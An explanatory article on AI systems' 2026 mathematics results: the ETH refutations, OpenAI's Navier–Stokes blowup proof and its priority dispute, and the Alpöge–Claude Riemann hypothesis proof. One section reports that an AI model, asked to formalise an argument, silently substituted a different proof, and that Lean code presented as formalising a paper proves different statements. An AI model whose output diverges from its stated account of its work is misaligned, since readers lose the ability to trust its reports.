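If the constant hidden in the *O* is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is about 0.66*n* when *n* is 2^100, 0.13*n* when *n* is 2^10,000 and 0.02*n* when *n* is 2^1,000,000. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, which is enough to refute ETH.

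Majdoddin (2026) explains Anthropic's method in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The method turns the counting problem into a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and each node has a table that assigns a value to every combination of its bits. The answer is the sum, over all possible settings of the bits, of the product of the tables' values. This sum takes a lot of computation because the nodes must agree on the bits they share. The algorithm rewrites the tests for agreement as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs, and calculates each term in the order that takes the least computation. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

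Neither algorithm has practical use. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's original version would beat the best existing methods on general 3-SAT only with more than about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Improvements lower this threshold to about 2^(8.6 × 10^9), whereas the observable universe contains around 2^266 atoms. With fewer than about 2^(10^10) variables, OpenAI's main algorithm is no better than trying every assignment. Majdoddin wrote the paper with Claude models, but two other researchers have calculated values that agree with parts of it.

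The result also leaves P versus NP unsettled. ETH was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so it can be false while P ≠ NP is true. If P equalled NP, some algorithm would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, meaning *n*^*c* steps for a fixed *c*. The new running time is much longer than that. When *n* is 2^100, it is about 2^(8 × 10^29) with the constant ignored, while *n*^10 is 2^1,000.

OpenAI said that its model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker running time than the paper, but one that still refutes ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to organise an independent review, but warned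 that their involvement did not certify the result. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the reviewers' verdict as pending.

Among specialists writing in November, Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false, whereas *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two companies "claim to refute" it. The case for accepting the disproof is strong. Anthropic's algorithm also has a Lean proof, and Majdoddin found that the two rely on different kinds of construction, so a mistake in one would probably not affect the other. Reviewers mainly still need to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended claim, since a formal claim about running time depends on how the code defines a computer and a step.

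With ETH disproved, Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out running times such as 2^(*n*^0.99), which the new algorithms don't achieve. Most of the old conclusions still follow from it, with slightly smaller exponents, but some more precise ones don't. One of these concerns a *k* × *k* table of points, from which you must choose one point in each row so that every two chosen points are connected. Trying every choice takes about *k*^*k* steps, and ETH implied that nothing much faster was possible. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that the new algorithms don't solve this problem faster in general, so whether a much faster method exists is now an open question.

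### Do disproofs suit AI systems?

Gowers misunderstood the news about the unit distance problem and spent an evening believing that a model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he expected a proof to need a major new idea. The September result on the Navier–Stokes equations is also a negative answer. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports an OpenAI proof that solutions can develop a singularity in finite time.

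There are two main reasons to think disproofs are easier for AI. A single exception disproves a general claim, and people may not have looked hard for exceptions to a claim they believed. The Jacobian counterexample illustrates the first reason, since a system can test each candidate by direct calculation. The other two disproofs don't have this advantage. The unit distance result needs an infinite sequence of point sets, and the ETH result needs an algorithm that works on inputs far too large for anyone to run, so both required a general proof that the construction works.

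Belief in the conjecture probably had a large effect on work on the unit distance problem. Bloom thinks most people who worked on it were trying to prove the conjecture, and Gowers had never considered that it might be false. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before its answer) and found that most of it was an attempt to build a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who studied the model's solution would have found one themselves if they had spent as long looking, but she adds that nobody had a particular reason to bring those experts together.

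Looking for a counterexample was not enough, though. Jacob Tsimerman briefly tried to build one from number fields and failed. He considered letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" because there were so many quantities to balance and such attempts often fail. Researchers' belief in a conjecture also explains less in the case of ETH, because anyone trying to speed up 3-SAT was already working towards a disproof, and The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* describes Williams as a longtime sceptic of the hypothesis.

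The main argument against the claim that disproofs are easy is that finding a counterexample can require knowledge from distant fields. According to Bloom, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the unit distance problem, try to disprove the conjecture, persist with number fields and know the relevant parts of class field theory, a branch of number theory that few geometers study. AI systems have an advantage because they were trained on text from many fields and can spend time on unpromising routes, but this advantage would help with proofs as well as disproofs.

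Gowers suggested measuring an argument's difficulty by the hints an expert would need. If an expert could reconstruct the argument in time *t* after receiving *k* bits of hints, its difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because the expert could also try all 2^*k* possible hints. The hint "look for a counterexample" is only one bit, but it is valuable when everybody expects a proof. He guessed that the unit distance argument needed only a few hints, since most of its ideas were already published. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Gowers suspected that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, the number of different distances among *n* points, would have needed many more hints. On this view, the number of surprising ideas an argument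 requires limits AI, and disproofs may need fewer on average.

Later results suggest that AI systems can do more than disprove conjectures. Of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August, at least five prove general statements, including the theorem on quantum games and the new limits on sphere packing. The cycle double cover conjecture turned out to be true, and three of Astra's five successes on Bloom's list were proofs. The result on the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November, was also a proof. We can't tell from these counts whether proofs or disproofs are easier, because nobody knows how many of the conjectures that AI systems failed to settle are false.

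The Unique Games Conjecture is a better test of Gowers's worry, because its proof seems to contain a major new idea. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz studied OpenAI's proof for several weeks with Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture, and other specialists. She considers its innovation a new kind of code, a way of representing data so that a few spot checks reveal errors. She first called it "alien craziness" and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. The proof has a Lean version, and by the end of October she could explain it to other computer scientists in a two-hour talk.

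## The Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had proved that a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof answers a version of the Clay Institute's Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force can push the fluid. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge claimed a stronger result with no outside force, but released it without some of the data needed to check it.

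### The equations

Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, sets out the official problem for the Clay Institute. The unknowns are the fluid's velocity *u* and its pressure *p*, at every position *x* and time *t*:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

div *u* = 0

The first equation is Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, for each small piece of fluid:

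- ∂*u*/∂*t* is how quickly the velocity at a fixed point changes.
- (*u*·∇)*u* appears because a moving fluid carries its own velocity along with it. Doubling every speed quadruples this term, so fast motion can feed on itself.
- *ν*Δ*u* is friction within the fluid. It pulls the velocity at each point towards the average around it, which smooths the flow. The number *ν* is the viscosity, high for honey and low for water.
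- −∇*p* is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- *f* is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller.

The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible, so as much flows into any region as flows out. Setting *ν* to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

The question is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. If not, it could develop a singularity, or blowup, in which the speed grows without limit as some finite time approaches. Real water can't do this, because it is made of molecules, so a singularity would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

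### Why the energy bound is too weak

Without an outside force, a fluid's total kinetic energy can't increase. This energy is the main quantity that mathematicians can bound, but in three dimensions the bound still allows very violent motion at small scales.

Suppose *u*(*x*, *t*) solves the equations without a force. Then so does *λu*(*λx*, *λ*²*t*) for any positive number *λ*, because every term in the first equation grows by the same factor, *λ*³. With *λ* = 2, the new flow has the same pattern at half the width, moves twice as fast and runs through its motion in a quarter of the time. Its energy is

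*λ*² × *λ*^−3 × (original energy) = (original energy)/*λ*.

The factor *λ*² comes from the higher speed and *λ*^−3 from the smaller volume, so a copy a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times faster but has only a thousandth of the energy.

Suppose a swirl passes its motion to a copy half as wide, which passes it to another half as wide again, and so on without end. At each stage the speed doubles, the energy required halves, and the time taken falls to a quarter. If the first stage takes one second, they all take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds. By then the speed would be infinite, even though the flow never broke the energy bound. Viscosity doesn't automatically prevent this, because friction and the self-carrying term grow by the same factor at each stage.

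The calculation shows only that the energy bound can't exclude such a cascade, not that one can happen. In two dimensions, the smaller area contributes a factor of *λ*^−2, so a smaller copy has as much energy as the original. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that two-dimensional flows stay smooth. In three dimensions, Terence Tao constructed an averaged version of the equations that has the same energy balance and blows up. Any proof that real flows stay smooth would therefore have to use more than the energy balance.

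Mathematicians have proved partial results. Jean Leray showed in 1934 that solutions always exist in a weaker sense that allows rough flows. Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg later showed that singularities must be rare. For example, a singularity can't persist for any length of time at a point that moves smoothly through the fluid. Fefferman thought it would be very hard to go further by these methods and wrote that "we probably need some deep, new ideas".

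### The Clay Institute's four statements

A proof of any one of these statements answers the official problem:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite in all directions | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in all directions | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | Infinite in all directions | Any smooth force | Some starting flow and force have no smooth solution for all time |
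| D | A pattern that repeats in all directions | Any smooth force | Some starting flow and force have no smooth solution for all time |

Statements A and C could both be true, since a fluid might always stay smooth when left alone and still break down under a carefully chosen force. Park (2026) wrote that the version OpenAI solved, with an outside force, doesn't qualify for the prize. This is a mistake, since Fefferman's statements C and D explicitly include a force.

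Fefferman's conditions allow a force but require it to be smooth at all times, including the moment of blowup, and to fade at great distances and late times. Without these conditions, anyone could write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and use the first equation to calculate the force that would produce it. That force would normally become infinite too, so the singularity would be built into the force from the start. For the force to stay smooth, the terms on the two sides of the equation must become enormous and cancel almost perfectly.

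### Work before September 2026

*Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), a set of lecture notes from June, described substantial activity and major conceptual progress on the problem in recent years. Much of this progress concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated an Euler fluid in a cylinder, with the top and bottom halves spinning in opposite directions, and found strong signs of a singularity. Chen and Hou announced a proof for this kind of flow in 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Proof ‘Blows Up’ Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (2022), the proof was 177 pages long, followed a decade of research and relied heavily on computer calculation. It also depended on the cylinder having a wall. Fefferman explained in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that a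 wall can help to cause a singularity, but "without a boundary it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa used a different method that needed neither a wall nor a computer. They combined an infinite sequence of layers, each a flow without a singularity, into a cascade that has one. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces can be rough. By 2023 they had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. With Fan Zheng they extended the method to fluids with a weakened form of friction, as *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) recounts. The force was still not smooth enough for the Clay problem.

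Buckmaster and Alpöge spent most of a year trying to make the force smooth, with help from Claude and from OpenAI's models. Progress was slow until August 2026. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up in infinite space under a smooth force. Buckmaster called the first proof a model wrote "the most horrendous I have ever read". He told colleagues that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for the ideas behind the Lean-checked proof.

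The Clay problem includes friction, which this result left out, and experts disagreed about how much that mattered. RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego* reports that Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending the pair's methods to the Navier–Stokes equations, given enough computing power and AI assistance. Camilla Nobili of the University of Surrey thought that repeating the same techniques would not be enough, because friction smooths a flow.

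### OpenAI's run

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that this rumour and the model's sudden improvement led the company to try the model on all six open Millennium problems and a few others. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

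The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. OpenAI gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it didn't direct all of them toward the same answer. It also set some easier problems, including blowup in the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve that problem for a fluid in infinite space with no outside force.

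OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the six Millennium problems. They moved agents to it from the others and gave those agents the solution to the easier Euler problem. One of the groups working on Navier–Stokes, with about 10,000 agents running at once, reached a proof on 5 September. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The run did not solve any of the other Millennium problems.

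| | Euler equations | Navier–Stokes equations | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 | Not published |
| Time to a proof | About 50 hours | 88 hours from the start of the run | |
| Messages | Not published | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | Not published | About 130 billion | About 300 billion |

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The Navier–Stokes agents produced roughly as much text as a million books. The 88 hours began when the first agents started. If those included the Euler agents, the main effort on Navier–Stokes lasted less than two days.

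Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Port's estimate was $10 million or more. It is unclear whether either figure includes the work on the other problems, which used more than half of the tokens.

People made several decisions that probably affected the outcome. They picked the easier problems, recognised that the Euler result was important and moved resources to follow it up. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on to the others. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance. People also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

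By OpenAI's account, the mathematical content of these prompts came from the agents. If so, the central argument was the AI system's, but people did more than pose the problem and check the answer. After seeing the agents' work, they chose which of six famous problems to pursue, which is an important part of research. The result therefore falls somewhere between autonomous and co-developed. One success in six is not a meaningful success rate, because OpenAI moved agents away from the other five problems partway through.

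### The singularity

In OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest. A smooth force sets it moving and creates a vortex, which spirals inwards while stretching along its axis. Because the fluid can't be compressed, the vortex gets thinner as it stretches, which makes it spin faster, like a skater pulling in their arms. The core shrinks quickly enough that its energy stays finite even as its speed goes to infinity.

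Mathematicians since Leray have looked for singularities that keep the same shape as they shrink. In the simplest version, the velocity at a time *t* before the blowup time *T* is

*u*(*x*, *t*) = (*T* − *t*)^(−1/2) *U*(*x*/√(*T* − *t*)),

where *U* is a fixed pattern. A hundred times closer to the blowup time, the pattern is ten times narrower and the fluid moves ten times faster. Exact solutions of this kind are strongly constrained when there is no force. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), a follow-up from September, starts from a self-similar flow that satisfies the equations only approximately. Its companion paper then adds rapidly oscillating pulses to cancel most of the error, and the small remainder can serve as a smooth outside force.

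One flow that blows up is not enough to prove statement C, because a different smooth solution might exist with the same starting conditions and force. OpenAI's paper therefore also proves that any acceptable solution would have to match the one it constructed until the singularity forms. The paper covers the repeating case as well, so it claims both C and D. It does not address whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, and A and B remained open.

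Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026) reports that the paper is 166 pages long. On 11 September the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled, and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

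Fefferman had expected the problem to need deep new ideas, and people supplied at least one of them, the use of an infinite cascade with an outside force, in the years before the run. OpenAI's system still had to keep the force smooth and overcome friction, which nobody had managed. The system did much more than routinely apply a known method, but it built on progress the field had made since 2000, and even since 2020.

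### The dispute over priority and data

OpenAI finished its Lean check on 6 September and contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge the same day, believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It learned that they had instead solved the Euler problem with an outside force. The pair released that result late on 7 September, along with similar results for two simpler fluid models, and OpenAI announced its own result about 12 hours later. It held a press call before publishing anything. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could at first run a machine check on the pair's proofs but not on OpenAI's.

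Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have rushed into a line of research after hearing about the pair's work. Very few people were trying to solve the Clay problem with a smooth force, so he was suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's model had done so. The two had also kept their drafts in Codex, and he wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained the model on them. He said that he asked about training but got no answer. He stressed that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the drafts and was not accusing anyone.

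OpenAI acknowledged that the rumour had prompted its run and recognised the pair's priority on the Euler problem with a force. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. At first it said it couldn't rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI later said an internal inquiry had ruled out any effect of Buckmaster's Codex prompts on the system, even through training. The later statement is much stronger, but it relies on OpenAI's investigation of itself.

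The two sides also disagreed about credit. Buckmaster said Bubeck had wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, and had asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster said he would go public. C5N's *Un matemático acusó a OpenAI de usar su trabajo* reports Bubeck's reply that it would have been inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Bubeck denied threatening Buckmaster's career and apologised for his choice of words.

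Comparing the proofs doesn't settle whether private drafts influenced the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approaches appeared to be different. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reports Bubeck's claim that the two Euler proofs use totally different means, but adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. The similarity could be innocent, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

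Even if the drafts influenced the model, they couldn't have given it the whole answer, because the pair's closest result to the Clay problem was an unverified proof for an easier version of the equations. The dispute is therefore more about how independently OpenAI's system worked than about whether AI systems can make progress on a problem like this, particularly as the pair had relied on AI too. The rumour was also a hint in Gowers's sense, because it suggested that a Millennium problem might now be solvable, though it didn't reveal the method. OpenAI might not have spent millions of dollars without it.

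### Do the paper and the Lean code match?

OpenAI published its argument as a paper and as Lean code, and described the code as a formalization of the paper's results. On 6 October, a group led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported two places where the paper and the code prove different things (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*).

They start with a simpler example. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. Astra found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem, but the original argument was still wrong.

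This can happen whenever an AI system revises a Lean proof until Lean accepts it. If the written argument has a gap, the system can find a different argument that Lean accepts, and nothing requires it to correct the paper.

The first mismatch in OpenAI's work concerns a step that reverses a derivative taken in a fixed direction. In the paper, controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of the input is enough to control *m* derivatives of the result. The closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so it proves less. The difference looks harmless, because the paper's argument relies on the sum of 1/(1 + |*k*|)³ over all points *k* of a two-dimensional grid being finite, which it is. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead, which is why it requires the extra derivative.

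The second mismatch is in the proof that no other acceptable solution exists. Both versions require a limit on the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The paper's limit depends on a measure of how much two possible solutions differ in speed. The Lean version's limit also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and is derived by another method. Neither limit simply follows from the other, so the Lean proof doesn't verify this step in the paper.

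Bastounis and colleagues say they are not claiming the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports Hansen's view that the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI's response that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

The same study argues that translating ordinary mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. But this result is about all possible texts, and people can still compare one particular paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues did this for two steps, with Astra's help, and described the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

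The case that OpenAI solved statement C is still strong, because it rests on the Lean code and its formal statement. Lean did not check the paper, the readable version of the proof, so the paper needs ordinary refereeing before anyone can rely on its intermediate steps. This is a practical problem for mathematicians who want to reuse the ideas. Bastounis and colleagues expect similar mismatches in OpenAI's Euler proof, though they have made only a preliminary examination.

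### Flow without an outside force

The Clay rules allowed the external force OpenAI used. But OpenAI's result didn't answer the more natural question of whether a fluid can blow up without such a force, entirely through its own motion.

Several groups worked on this question for simpler equations. OpenAI's Euler result has no force. In *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) found an approximate self-similar singularity, also without a wall, with a neural network trained to satisfy the equations. They presented it as evidence rather than a proof, and reduced the remaining work to a large but finite list of explicit estimates. In October, *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* claimed a singularity in a model of fluid seeping through a porous material, one of the two simpler models for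 which Buckmaster and Alpöge had used a force. Its construction adds infinitely many changes to the starting state. They are small enough that their total remains smooth, but the flow they produce becomes arbitrarily steep as more are added.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that solutions to the full Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* called this stronger than OpenAI's result, which it would be if correct. For a fluid in infinite space, a singularity without a force would disprove statement A. It would also prove statement C, because a force of zero counts as smooth.

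The proof depends on numerical data, and the pair didn't release the file needed to check one of its main steps, though they say in the paper that it will follow. In computer-assisted proofs of this general kind, such as Chen and Hou's, a program typically finds an approximate solution, and a calculation with guaranteed error limits then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The approximation alone isn't a proof, because a small error can grow quickly near a singularity.

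As of about 22 November, the file was still missing, and Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had checked the result. It is unclear whether the file has appeared since. Until independent mathematicians can run the calculation, blowup without an outside force remains a claim by two people with a good record on closely related problems.

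## The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, the day Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their fluid paper, Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This time outsiders had everything they needed to check the result, and within two days several had checked it and found no error. In early December nobody could yet explain the whole proof.

### Zeros and the error in counting primes

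Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number *n*, roughly one number in log *n* is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated how many primes there are up to *x* by adding up these chances. Up to a million, the estimate is 78,627 and the true count is 78,498 (Datta, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, 2026). Up to a trillion, the estimate is about 37.6 billion and is off by only about 38,000 (Freedom Bunker, *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?*, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the estimate can be from the true count for any *x*.

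The zeta function connects the primes to this error. For *s* greater than 1,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + … = 1/(1 − 2^−*s*) × 1/(1 − 3^−*s*) × 1/(1 − 5^−*s*) × …

The product has one factor for each prime. Multiplying it out gives every term of the sum exactly once, because each whole number breaks into primes in only one way. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have two parts and correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many points whose first coordinate, the real part, lies between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that these other zeros all have real part 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line.

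Each zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If the zero has real part *β*, its wave grows roughly like *x*^*β*. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side, so if there were any, at least one wave would grow faster than √*x*. When *x* is a trillion, √*x* is a million, but *x*^0.75 is a billion. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error is always less than √*x* log *x*/(8*π*) once *x* reaches 2,657. When *x* is a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million. Counting primes can't establish whether the hypothesis is true, because the wave from a zero very high up the plane starts out far too small to notice.

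### What people had proved

One of two main approaches to the zeros was to show that none lie near the edge of the strip where they could occur. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved that no zero has real part 1, which was enough to show that the relative error in Gauss's estimate shrinks toward zero. Later work extended this to a zero-free region just inside the edge. But that region keeps narrowing higher up the strip, so before 2026 nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

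The other direction was to show that many zeros do lie on the line. *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (Claude, 2026) recounts the history:

| Year | Who | Zeros shown to lie on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | G. H. Hardy | Infinitely many |
| 1942 | Atle Selberg | Some fixed share, too small to be worth calculating |
| 1974 | Norman Levinson | 1/3 |
| 1989 | Brian Conrey | 2/5 |
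| 2020 | Kyle Pratt and three others | 5/12, or about 41.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude | 67.2% |

The last row came from a failed attempt on the hypothesis itself. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it ran about 60 agents for a day and a half. During that time he mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Two of the agents developed the main ideas, and 30 others looked for new ones and found none. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, about one four-thousandth of the output of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents.

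The argument combined previously published work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery used sums over primes to study how the zeros are spaced, but he had to assume the hypothesis to interpret the result. Four mathematicians later showed that the calculation with primes holds without that assumption. The remaining step was to deal with zeros that might be off the line.

Take the *N* zeros in a long stretch of the strip, between some height and twice that height. Claude's paper builds a matrix, or grid of numbers, from them. Each zero on the line adds a positive piece to the matrix, and each mirrored pair off the line adds one positive and one negative piece. You can also calculate the matrix from primes alone, without knowing where the zeros are. Its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions, turn out to add up to about *N*, and their squares to about 4*N*/3. An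 inequality about matrices then shows that the number of distinct zeros on the line is at least about

4*N* − 2*N* − 4*N*/3 = 2*N*/3.

A better choice of matrix raises the figure from two thirds to 67.2%. Conrey examined the paper at short notice, as did Dan Goldston, an expert whose work the proof uses. Anthropic also released a Lean proof. The result is autonomous under the definitions used here, because Sumner contributed no mathematics.

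It did not help settle the hypothesis, though. The method can't detect zeros off the line if they make up a vanishing share of the total, and it works equally well for some similar functions known to have such zeros. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

OpenAI's October release took a different approach and contained a new zero-free region, the partial result that had so impressed Kontorovich. A zero-free region is closer in spirit to the hypothesis because it excludes every zero from part of the strip, rather than most zeros from most of it. But it also allows exceptions to the hypothesis, and the proof that Alpöge released six weeks later came from another method.

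### Stepanov's method

Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge built on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where arithmetic wraps round at a prime *q*, like the hours on a clock. There you count the solutions of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 instead of counting primes. There are about *q* solutions, and the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is that the error in this estimate is at most a fixed multiple of √*q*. André Weil had proved this in the 1940s using a great deal of geometry, and Stepanov proved it with little more than polynomials.

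He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, with high multiplicity. Multiplicity counts repeated factors, so (*x* − 5)³ has a zero of multiplicity three at 5. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros when you count them this way, so it can have zeros of multiplicity *m* at no more than *D*/*m* points. In simplified form, Stepanov could keep the degree down to about *mq* + *cq*, where *c* is a constant, provided that *m* was not much larger than √*q*. The number of solutions is then at most about

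(*mq* + *cq*)/*m* = *q* + *cq*/*m*.

With *m* close to √*q*, the error is about *c*√*q*, which is what the hypothesis requires. A similar argument gives the lower limit.

The obstacle for whole numbers is multiplicity. You can force a polynomial to have a repeated zero at a point by making its derivatives zero there as well. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, and for decades nobody found a good enough substitute.

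### The chain of theta lifts

Alpöge instead uses a long chain of theta lifts. A theta function is a sum over squares, such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, where *q* is now a variable, and it has many symmetries that are not obvious from the sum. A theta lift uses a function of this type to turn one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another on a different space. Each lift in the chain plays the role that multiplicity plays in Stepanov's argument.

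The aim is to control a weighted count of primes that adds log *p* for every power of a prime *p* up to *X*. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this sum stays within about √*X* of *X*, apart from logarithmic factors. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude suggested making the chain √*X* lifts long. For primes up to a trillion, that is a million lifts. "And yet, what else could it be?" Alpöge added. The choice looks natural beside Stepanov's, where the multiplicity is about √*q*, but someone still had to see that a chain that long could be made to work.

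Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step outline of the proof, written by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. The outline connects the primes to elliptic curves, which are given by cubic equations like the one above, and in particular to curves with extra symmetry. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. These two properties conflict. For example, a nonzero whole number divisible by 2^20 must be at least 1,048,576, so a separate upper bound on the number limits how divisible it can be. This resembles Stepanov's comparison between the degree of a polynomial and the multiplicity of its zeros.

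The details are much less accessible. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working draft about the zeta function, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions stated in classical language. The draft doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for them.

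### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge had prepared for this problem for years. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that when he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told an interviewer that he dreamed of solving it. By his account, he thought of combining two approaches that already worked together in a much simpler problem, and he guided Claude to the right counterpart for whole numbers. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", supplying the length of the chain and tens of other steps that left him in awe.

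The proof therefore counts as co-developed under the definitions used here. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledges limited mastery of some of the mathematics, especially higher-rank automorphic forms. In a footnote, he warned that his description of Claude's part drew on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

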